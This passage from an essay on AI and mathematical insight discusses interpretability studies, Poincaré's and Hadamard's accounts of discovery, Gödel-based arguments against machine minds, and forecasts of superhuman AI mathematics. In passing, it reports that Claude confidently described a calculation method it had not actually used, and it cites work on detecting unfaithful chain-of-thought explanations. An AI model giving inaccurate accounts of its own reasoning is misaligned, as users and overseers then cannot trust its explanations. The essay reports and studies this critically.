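Anthropic compares these patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain for speech and deliberate reasoning. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the human version. Anthropic's researchers also acknowledge differences. For example, the brain's workspace relies on signals that travel back and forth, while the model passes information through its layers in one direction.

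Larger studies have looked at whole solutions. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) had eight open models solve 3,800 problems and recorded each model's internal activity as it reprocessed its own solutions. Software then grouped similar recordings without using the problems' topics. Two AI judges found that the solutions in 77–82% of the groups shared a specific approach, such as checking a finite list of cases. They found a shared approach in only 6–11% of the control groups, which mixed solutions from different groups.

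The team also asked the models to solve the same problem in different ways. In seven of eight tests, changing the approach tended to move the solution to another group, while rewording the problem usually did not. Mathematicians also see problems from different fields as similar when the same trick solves both. But solutions that use the same approach probably use similar words, so the recordings may partly reflect the solutions' wording.

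Some of this internal organisation develops with skill. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models good at sums such as 143 + 81 divide the work among their components, while models that struggle with arithmetic do not.

### Which written steps matter

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text of a model's chain of thought shows which steps mattered. They stopped a solution after each step, let the model continue from there 50 times, and measured how often it reached the same final answer as before. They counted a step as important if it changed this rate substantially.

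In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly. This remark had no effect on its chances of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It found a wrong sign there, and its chances rose from about 52% to 94%. The two remarks look equally important on the page. Language models picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but they missed much of what the measurements showed.

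Du and colleagues also studied why some models perform better than others. In the largest of three models, 39% of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 25% in the smallest. Letting a model reason at length raised this share from 24% to 61%. They conclude that better performance comes from having more problems "effectively solved before the response begins".

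That conclusion goes too far, because a high chance of success at the first step shows that the model is reliable, not that it has already computed the answer. A student who is reliable at long division will probably get the next problem right, but still has to do the working. In the same study, nearly all solutions to the harder competition problems contained at least one step that mattered. The models were small by current standards, and the study included no research problems.

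*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with its internal activity on general-knowledge questions. The two developed more similarly when the written reasoning was faithful, especially towards the end. If the same is true in mathematics, such comparisons could help identify misleading explanations.

The reasoning that OpenAI published for the unit distance problem is better evidence than the later walkthrough for the sphere packing bound. But these findings mean that even there, a remark that looks like the turning point, such as the model's early one about fields of enormous degree, may have had no effect. OpenAI could test this by restarting the model many times from just before the remark and from just after it, and comparing how often it finds a proof.

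### Sudden insight in people

Henri Poincaré gave the best-known account of a mathematical discovery. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. One night he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas "collide until pairs interlocked". By morning he had shown that some of these functions did exist. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus, he suddenly realised that the transformations he had used were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once but did not verify it until he got home.

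The mathematician Jacques Hadamard discusses this story in his 1945 book *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*. He adds that a noise once woke him and he immediately saw the solution to a problem he had long worked on, using an approach he had never tried. He also quotes Carl Friedrich Gauss, who solved a problem after years of failure and could not say what had connected his earlier knowledge to the solution. MacTutor's *Jacques Hadamard's mathematician's mind* lists the stages in Hadamard's account of invention as preparation, incubation, illumination and verification.

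If these stories are accurate, mathematicians also have limited access to their own reasoning. Gauss, however, knew that he could not explain his success, whereas Claude confidently described a method it had not used.

Poincaré's description also resembles a search. Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* presents his view that creation means choosing the few useful combinations from a vast number. AlphaEvolve needs a scorer, but Poincaré's mind did the selecting itself, before he had checked anything.

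But the stories are weak evidence. Poincaré told his story more than 25 years after the events, and nobody recorded how often he had felt equally certain and been wrong. Hadamard criticised early surveys of mathematicians for asking how they had succeeded but not how they had failed, and noted that few leading mathematicians had replied. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* questions whether romantic stories about great scientists are true and describes a continuing debate about whether insight comes from conscious or unconscious work.

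The Week's *Researchers observe mathematicians describe unpredictability prior to 'eureka' moment* (2025) reports that psychologists filmed six PhD-level mathematicians working on difficult competition problems at a blackboard, and analysed more than 4,600 moments. According to *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, the mathematicians' behaviour became less predictable before they had an insight. Around one "aha!", for example, a mathematician began to move between formulas and diagrams they had not previously connected.

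An insight that feels instant can therefore have a visible build-up. Scientific American notes that the cause is unclear. An idea already forming may have changed the mathematicians' behaviour, or frustration may have led them to look for new connections, one of which gave them the idea.

The feeling of sudden understanding can also be accurate. In *Now I Get It!*, Barot, Chevalier and colleagues (2024) taught 56 people how the idea of a straight line extends to curved surfaces. Of these, 61% reported a Eureka moment, and such moments were associated with real learning and applying the idea to new surfaces. The result may not apply to research, because discovering a new concept is much harder than learning a known one.

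### Human habits that models may not need

Mathematicians who are stuck often try a few special cases and look for a pattern. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, observe that AI models can solve complicated problems without directly reproducing this habit, although the models learned from proofs by people who had it. They do not report an experiment to test this observation.

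Models can work from special cases, though they sometimes succeed without doing so. AlphaEvolve found general rules from good solutions for small sizes, and the Riemann proof began with a simpler problem in finite arithmetic, but Alpöge chose that starting point.

One reason they might use it less is their training. Klowden and Tao point out that published papers focus on successful proofs and omit much of the trial and error behind them. A model that learns from these papers sees few records of how anyone found the proofs. Better records of failed attempts could reduce this difference.

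Experienced mathematicians also judge an argument by what Klowden and Tao call its "smell". Before checking the details, they notice whether the author has a clear strategy and knows where the main difficulty is. A model trained only to be correct could write an "odorless" proof, which passes every check but teaches readers less than they expect. For example, AlphaProof's solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

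Klowden and Tao add that people get some of their mathematical intuition from sight, movement and familiarity with the physical world. The square of dots is persuasive partly because the reader can picture each new layer fitting around the last. A language model has no comparable experience of moving objects, but nobody has shown which theorems this makes harder for it to find.

### Process, style and scale

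The differences Ding measured are differences in writing style unless better evidence connects them to how the systems work. Style can also change quickly, as it did when citations improved between First Proof's second and third batches. The missing "smell" is partly stylistic too, but an author who never knew which step was difficult could not point it out to readers.

The breadth shown on Zador's map may result from scale. A model is trained on text from far more fields than any person has time to learn, but a group of specialists might match that breadth, as Wood believes they could have done for the unit distance problem. The number of attempts a system can make and how long it can keep working are also matters of scale.

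The clearest evidence that machines and people work differently comes from small calculations, where researchers have observed a model using one method and describing another. Machines and people probably also differ in their experience of the physical world. But when a model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps, it followed the order a person would use, so a model's hidden process is not necessarily unlike a person's.

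The ability to copy a system exactly also changes how it can search. Du and colleagues could return a model to the same sentence 50 times and see where each attempt led. A company can similarly start thousands of agents from one promising idea, all with the same knowledge. A team of mathematicians can divide up a problem, but its members have to explain an idea to one another before they can all work on it.

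## Arguments for and against a difference in kind

Studying today's AI systems can show how they differ from mathematicians now, but not whether every future machine must differ. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that no computer can match the human mind, because people can see the truth of statements that the computer cannot prove. If his argument works, it applies to future machines too. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two widely read books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

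### Gödel's theorems and the mind

Lucas and Penrose start from two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about *formal systems*, which consist of fixed axioms and rules that a computer can apply. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. As Enayat explains, a consistent system capable of modest arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements unproved, and with slightly more arithmetic it cannot prove its own consistency. The argument then goes as follows:

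1. Suppose a machine could prove everything that human mathematicians can. Its theorems would all come from some formal system, F.
2. Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "F does not prove G".
3. If F is consistent, it does not prove G. That is just what G says, so G is true.
4. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine cannot prove it. So the machine cannot prove everything that mathematicians can.

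In step 3, the mathematician has proved only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. By assumption, F contains everything that mathematicians can prove, so they would have to know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument.

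People's reasoning sometimes contains contradictions. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they lead to a contradiction. Lucas compared such errors to a machine's occasional malfunctions, since people correct them once they notice. But correcting the known errors does not show that no others remain, and machines can correct errors too.

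Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no person could ever solve. His theorems do not rule out the second possibility.

A language model is also not the kind of machine that Lucas described. Its fixed rules determine how it computes the next word, not which statements it may assert. It makes mistakes and contradicts itself, so its assertions do not form a consistent system, and Gödel's theorems do not limit what an inconsistent system can assert. Alan Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, saying that such theorems restrict machines that never make mistakes but do not limit how intelligent a fallible machine could be.

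A model that submits its proofs to Lean is closer to Lucas's machine, because Lean accepts only what follows from its axioms. If those axioms are consistent, the model cannot prove in Lean that they are. But a mathematician who works from the same axioms cannot prove it either. Both can add an axiom stating that the old ones are consistent, though the new axiom might be false.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems seldom matter in practice. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) quotes the number theorist Minhyong Kim's remark that the practising mathematician "hardly ever worries about Gödel". Infinitely many interesting statements have proofs, and the Riemann hypothesis may be one of them.

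### Searching and seeing

Many mathematicians who doubt that machines have insight rely on a simpler idea, that machines only search for answers while people see why they are true. They usually compare the machines to Deep Blue, which played chess by brute force. Klainerman similarly argues that a machine that proves a fact only by checking a huge number of cases may not reveal any "unifying principle" behind it.

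The comparison with chess does not settle how machines do mathematics, though. In a 2026 essay for Boston Review, the number theorist Michael Harris mocks an argument that circulates among his colleagues: AI solved Go, Go is a game, and mathematics is a game, so AI will solve mathematics. The conclusion does not follow, because what is true of one game need not be true of every game. The sceptics' comparison has the same flaw, since one machine may win at chess by search while another finds proofs in a different way.

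Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, looks at mathematical results instead. Language models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts, so he would expect them to do best on problems best solved by trying many ideas, none of them especially new, until one works. He would expect people to do better, for the moment, on problems best solved by studying them deeply until the solution becomes clear. Experts' reactions gave this some support. The experts were often amazed at first, but then realised that a suitable specialist could have found the same approach with a small hint.

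Gowers wrote this in August 2026 and expected it to go out of date quickly. The Unique Games proof came two months later, with a code that Dana Moshkovitz considered completely new.

Human mathematicians search too. Gowers lists several ways to find an object with a desired property, and the first is to try the standard examples one by one. In a subtler method, the mathematician starts proving that an unspecified object has the property, notes each condition the proof needs, and then looks for an object that meets them all. This is still a search, but each step narrows it.

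A competition problem from 2024 shows how hard it can be to distinguish search from insight. The task is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large n. The only solution is a = b = 1. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the problem using remainders on division by ab + 1.

This choice works. If a = 2 and b = 3, then ab + 1 is 7, which divides both numbers when n = 5 (35 and 245) but neither when n = 6 (67 and 731). The remainders on division by 7 repeat every six steps, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant. For any a and b, there are likewise infinitely many n for which ab + 1 divides both numbers, and infinitely many for which they leave the same remainders as b + 1 and a + 1. If the greatest common divisor becomes constant, ab + 1 must therefore divide both b + 1 and a + 1, which it is too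 large to do unless a and b are both 1.

The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* (2025), compares this with his own solution. He looked at remainders on division by a prime p, as number theorists often do, and some algebra suggested that there would be trouble if p divided ab + 1. This gave him a reason to consider ab + 1, whereas AlphaProof's solution introduces it without explanation. Venkatesh can only guess that the system may have tried many numbers to see which simplified the problem.

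Venkatesh's first step weakens the sceptics' argument from this contrast. He calls that step "by now a reflex". Nothing in the problem suggested using primes, but he had learned from years of training that doing so often helps. His insight started with a trained guess, and AlphaProof's choice may have too. If so, the two differ in degree, in how many guesses they need and how well they use what they learn from each one.

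### Bodies and meanings

Klainerman thinks insight involves more than good guesses. A mathematician may picture a geometric relation or sense a pattern before finding words for it. Albert Einstein told Jacques Hadamard that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. Language models learn from texts that people wrote after finding the words. Klainerman argues that the models therefore have the finished work but not the act of imagination behind it, and that they also lack the experience of living in a body, which shapes how people think.

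Venkatesh gives an example of how spatial experience enters abstract mathematics. Suppose that Anna and Carl live two miles apart and Ben lives no more than a mile from either of them. Anyone can see that Ben's house is exactly halfway between the other two. Mathematicians often treat functions as points, with a suitable definition of the distance between them. By the same reasoning, if functions f and h are 2 apart and g is within 1 of each, then g is their average. One could prove this with inequalities about integrals, but the language of points and distances makes it obvious.

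The logic of a geometric proof does not depend on the picture. David Hilbert reportedly said that one must be able to replace "point, line, plane" with "table, chair, beer glass" without affecting the proofs. Henri Poincaré admired Hilbert's axioms but objected that Hilbert ignored their psychological origins. Venkatesh agrees with Poincaré that these origins matter, since nobody would understand geometry expressed in terms of chairs.

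Computers have already produced mathematics that fits human minds badly. A *group* is a set with a way of combining its members, such as addition, that obeys a few simple rules. William McCune used a program called OTTER to show that a single rule is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Anyone who knows the usual rules can simplify the left side to u. Surprisingly, all the usual rules also follow from this one. OTTER's proof takes only about thirty lines, but Venkatesh shows that even the step from one line to the next is hard to follow. Breaking the steps into smaller ones would make the proof unmanageably long.

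OTTER's rule is a machine result that people can check but would never choose to think with. Venkatesh says he could not use it to teach what a group is. Still, the objection is to the rule's size and inconvenience, and a patient reader could follow the whole proof.

OpenAI's agents designed a shrinking vortex without any bodily experience of moving water. People have no bodily experience of 24 dimensions either, and they think about the 24-dimensional Leech lattice by analogy and calculation. Language models can learn many of the same analogies from text.

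The mathematician Alex Kontorovich gave another reply in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*. Drawing on a remark he attributes to Richard Feynman, he points out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings as birds do. He does not claim that AI therefore understands mathematics, and says he does not know what "understands" would mean here. His comparison shows that a different mechanism can achieve the same result, but not that understanding can be achieved in this way.

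If concepts exist partly to make up for limited human memory, machines may have less use for them. Venkatesh says that machines and concepts "compete for a similar function", because both spare people work. He and his co-authors once built an elaborate set of ideas to decide whether a single number was positive or negative, which they would not have done if a machine could have determined the sign. He thinks mathematicians may change their concepts so much in response to machines that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could hardly understand one another. Mathematics could then become stranger even if nothing limits what machines can do.

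### Solving problems and building theories

Klainerman's main argument, that solving problems differs from building theories, rests on the contrast between Abel and Galois. Abel's theorem rules out a general solution in radicals for equations of degree five, while Galois's theory also determines which equations have such a solution.

Galois considered the ways to rearrange an equation's solutions that preserve every algebraic relation between them. For x⁵ = 2, there are 20 such rearrangements. For x⁵ = x + 1, all 120 rearrangements qualify. The group of 20 breaks down into pieces that correspond to taking roots, while the group of 120 does not, so a formula with roots can express the solutions of the first equation but not those of the second. Galois replaced a question about formulas with a question about symmetry, and mathematicians have used the same idea far beyond equations.

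According to Klainerman, AI's training explains why it has not done anything comparable. Training improves a system's performance at a goal people have chosen, such as predicting the next word or satisfying a proof checker. A *loss function* measures how far the system is from that goal. Klainerman asks, "What is the loss function for discovering algebra", and he asks the same about calculus and evolution.

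A system can acquire abilities that its training did not directly reward. Natural selection, for example, favoured survival and reproduction but still produced people who discovered algebra. Klainerman accepts that optimisation can produce unexpected abilities, but says that those who expect more must explain how it would lead to whole new conceptual frameworks. Nobody has yet explained this in detail.

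Gamburd describes a test proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, in which a machine prover with no outside data or theory is asked to prove a conjecture that Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916. The product q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴… multiplies out to q − 24q² + 252q³ and so on. Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, the number in front of qᵖ is at most 2p^(11/2) in size. For p = 3, the limit is about 842 and the actual number is 252. A schoolchild can check small cases, but Pierre Deligne's proof depends on decades of theory in geometry. Sarnak predicts that the machine would fail on this conjecture and on most theorems whose known proofs rely on such theories.

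Tao makes a related point in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), saying that AI owes its success to "very mature theories and textbooks".

No individual mathematician would pass Sarnak's test either. Deligne learned from other people's theories before he extended them. Humanity did create the theories from nothing, but that took many people thousands of years. A fair test would give a large community of machines time to develop and teach its own mathematics. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, propose experiments of this kind, with artificial communities that differ in memory, reasoning and initial concepts. If communities with very different abilities all invented something like the mathematical concept of a group, this would suggest that the concept does not depend on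 human psychology.

For now, the best evidence is whether mathematicians adopt concepts that machines have made. They have adopted machine *methods*. Several papers use the unit distance proof's idea of letting the degree of a number field grow, but number fields are an old human concept. People recognised the hypercubes in the output of AlphaEvolve's card-shuffling program, and people later defined the "magic words" that help to explain them. The code in the Unique Games proof may be the best candidate for a machine-made concept. It would count as one if complexity theorists began to use it on other problems and teach it to their students.

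It has not yet become a standard tool, but that means little after two months. Hadari and Koberda give the example of Property (T), which David Kazhdan introduced in the 1960s. At first it looked like an obscure technical condition, and his original paper did not fully explain its power. Mathematicians later found consequences of it in many fields.

### What mathematics is for

Other arguments concern why people do mathematics. Venkatesh told Quanta Magazine that he hopes AI will lead mathematicians to put "much more value on human understanding". He thinks of his own work as exploring an unfamiliar landscape and looking for a story about it that will interest his colleagues. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product. On this view, a machine's proof is material people can use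 to reach understanding, and the work is unfinished until they do.

This is a claim about value, and it would hold even if machines understood every theorem perfectly. When Venkatesh arrived at graduate school, he met people who were much better at mathematics than he was. He was still happy to spend his life on it, and their understanding was no substitute for his own. Daniel Litt imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them. He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would start asking questions at once, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. They would still have work to do, even with guides who understood everything.

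For the same reason, the claim about value is not evidence about whether machines understand. Venkatesh himself sees no reason why a machine could not produce something he would find interesting. Hadari and Koberda imagine two identical papers, one by a person and one by AI, and argue that a reader can get the same knowledge, and perhaps the same understanding, from either. A paper used to be evidence that its author had understood something, but a paper written by AI is not evidence that the person who submitted it did.

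Michael Harris goes further, writing that understanding "can only be established on the basis of a shared culture". He supports this with a remark by Andrew Blumberg, an organiser of First Proof, that mathematicians tend to assume a colleague's proof is offered in good faith because colleagues have reputations to protect. A machine has no reputation to protect and can produce wrong proofs endlessly.

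Blumberg's remark is a good reason to check a machine's proof before trusting it. But a lack of reputation does not prevent anyone from understanding a proof, and testers can create other incentives, as First Proof did in October when it began deducting marks for wrong answers.

A person can also understand something that the community does not. In 1952 the schoolteacher Kurt Heegner solved Gauss's famous problem of determining which number systems of a certain type have only one way to factorise each number. He used methods from an old textbook by Heinrich Weber. Venkatesh recounts that mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, partly because he was an outsider, and then found it essentially valid. Heegner shared the community's culture in the sense that he had learned from its earlier work, but language models learn from that work too.

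Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, makes the narrower claim that AI may suggest promising questions, but the mathematical community decides which are interesting or deep. This must be true if "interesting" means interesting to that community. The claim leaves open whether a machine could learn to predict those judgements, or even persuade mathematicians to change them.

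### Tsimerman's forecast

Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture himself, received a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was going to work for an AI company. According to *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026), he suggested at the end of his medal lecture that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

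When Understanding AI asked Tsimerman about the view that AI will be bad at building theories, he replied that people had first said AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and then that it could win competitions but would never do research. Yu Deng, who received a Fields Medal at the same congress, expects people to supply new theories while AI fills in technical details. But he adds that as AI gets stronger, "we'll redefine what are technical details". If people do that, no machine achievement could count against the claim that the important part is human, so critics would have to say in advance what sort of definition or theory would change their minds.

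Klainerman calls Tsimerman's forecast irresponsible, partly because of its effect on young mathematicians. He argues that AI's proofs, even correct ones, do not justify the forecast. He also warns against a fixation on famous problems and gives OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as an example. The flow it constructs is probably very unstable, so studying it reveals little about real fluids. He would prefer a proof that flows stay smooth for all but a small set of starting conditions, though he considers such a proof far beyond both people and AI at present.

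Events since July have supported Tsimerman's view on proofs. In August, Gowers reasoned that if language models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced a great many results, because they work so fast. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. They show that AI can now produce results in large numbers, but nearly all the famous ones answer questions that people had asked. There is much less evidence about conjectures and definitions.

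Tsimerman's argument from past failures is also weaker for theories than for proofs, because no checker can give a model quick feedback on a theory. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told Understanding AI that AI might remain unable to come up with fundamentally new ideas, or might gain that ability as training continues. He said the evidence so far fits both possibilities.

Even if Tsimerman is right, humans and machines could become closer in mathematical ability while their concepts grew further apart. A definition can be insightful for a machine with an enormous memory but useless to a person, like OTTER's rule for groups.

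### When a model explains its own proof

Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities. On this account, a model that proves a theorem and can also explain, adapt and extend the proof understands that proof.

For the competition problem about aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, a tester could first ask why ab + 1 works. A good answer is that a times −b leaves remainder 1 on division by ab + 1, so −b behaves like 1/a when only remainders matter. The tester could then ask what happens if the numbers are aⁿ − b and bⁿ − a instead. The same method works with ab − 1, and it shows that a and b cannot both be greater than 1.

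A model that only imitates the first solution will probably repeat that a = b = 1 is the only answer, but when a = 1, every b greater than 1 works. The first number is then always 1 − b, which divides the second, so their greatest common divisor is always b − 1. This small change tests whether a model can use the reasoning behind the first proof or only reproduce its steps.

Current models have shown some of these abilities on much harder proofs. Astra explained to Moshkovitz what the noise test in the Unique Games proof guarantees, and Claude helped Luke Sernau's team shorten the Riemann proof. Neither case counts as a test, because people chose the questions and took part in the work. In the Unique Games case, Astra was also explaining a proof that a different, unreleased model had written.

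Some people would not accept even a perfect score as proof of understanding. Hadari and Koberda hold that understanding must be directed at something, and that well-organised information alone is not enough. They consider it unsettled whether AI systems can have this directedness. Michael Harris observes that philosophers define mathematical understanding in incompatible ways, and that whether machines have it may depend on "your favorite philosopher's answer". But teachers never observe directedness in their students either. They judge understanding by asking for explanations and setting new problems, and it would be odd to reject that standard only when a machine meets it.

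A model could pass these tests and still be unable to build theories. Hadari and Koberda distinguish understanding from *making sense*, which involves revising one's wider picture of a subject to accommodate something new. After Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai discovered geometries in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails, mathematicians had to change their idea of what geometry was. Explaining and adapting one's own proof does not require such a large revision.

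### Current AI and any possible machine

The arguments about search and theory-building concern current AI. Companies could weaken the search argument by publishing complete records of a model finding a hard proof by following a plan. The theory-building argument would be refuted if mathematicians adopted and taught a theory made by a machine.

Klainerman's argument about bodies extends beyond today's language models. He doubts that cameras and mechanical limbs would be enough, because a robot would still not feel hunger, pain, fear or desire. He also believes that mathematical objects exist beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger reality. He points out that damage to a radio can stop the music even though the radio is not its source, and suggests that the brain may likewise not fully explain thought. If the mind has a kind of access to mathematics that no physical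 device could have, the difference would hold for any machine. But nobody has found a way to detect that access in the mathematics itself. People might once have cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence of it, but an AI system has now helped to produce one.

The Gödel argument would also apply to every computer, but it fails because people cannot prove that their own reasoning is consistent. That leaves the argument about value, which is that people can still want to understand mathematics for themselves however capable machines become. This wish gives them a reason to study a machine's proof even if the machine understands it completely.
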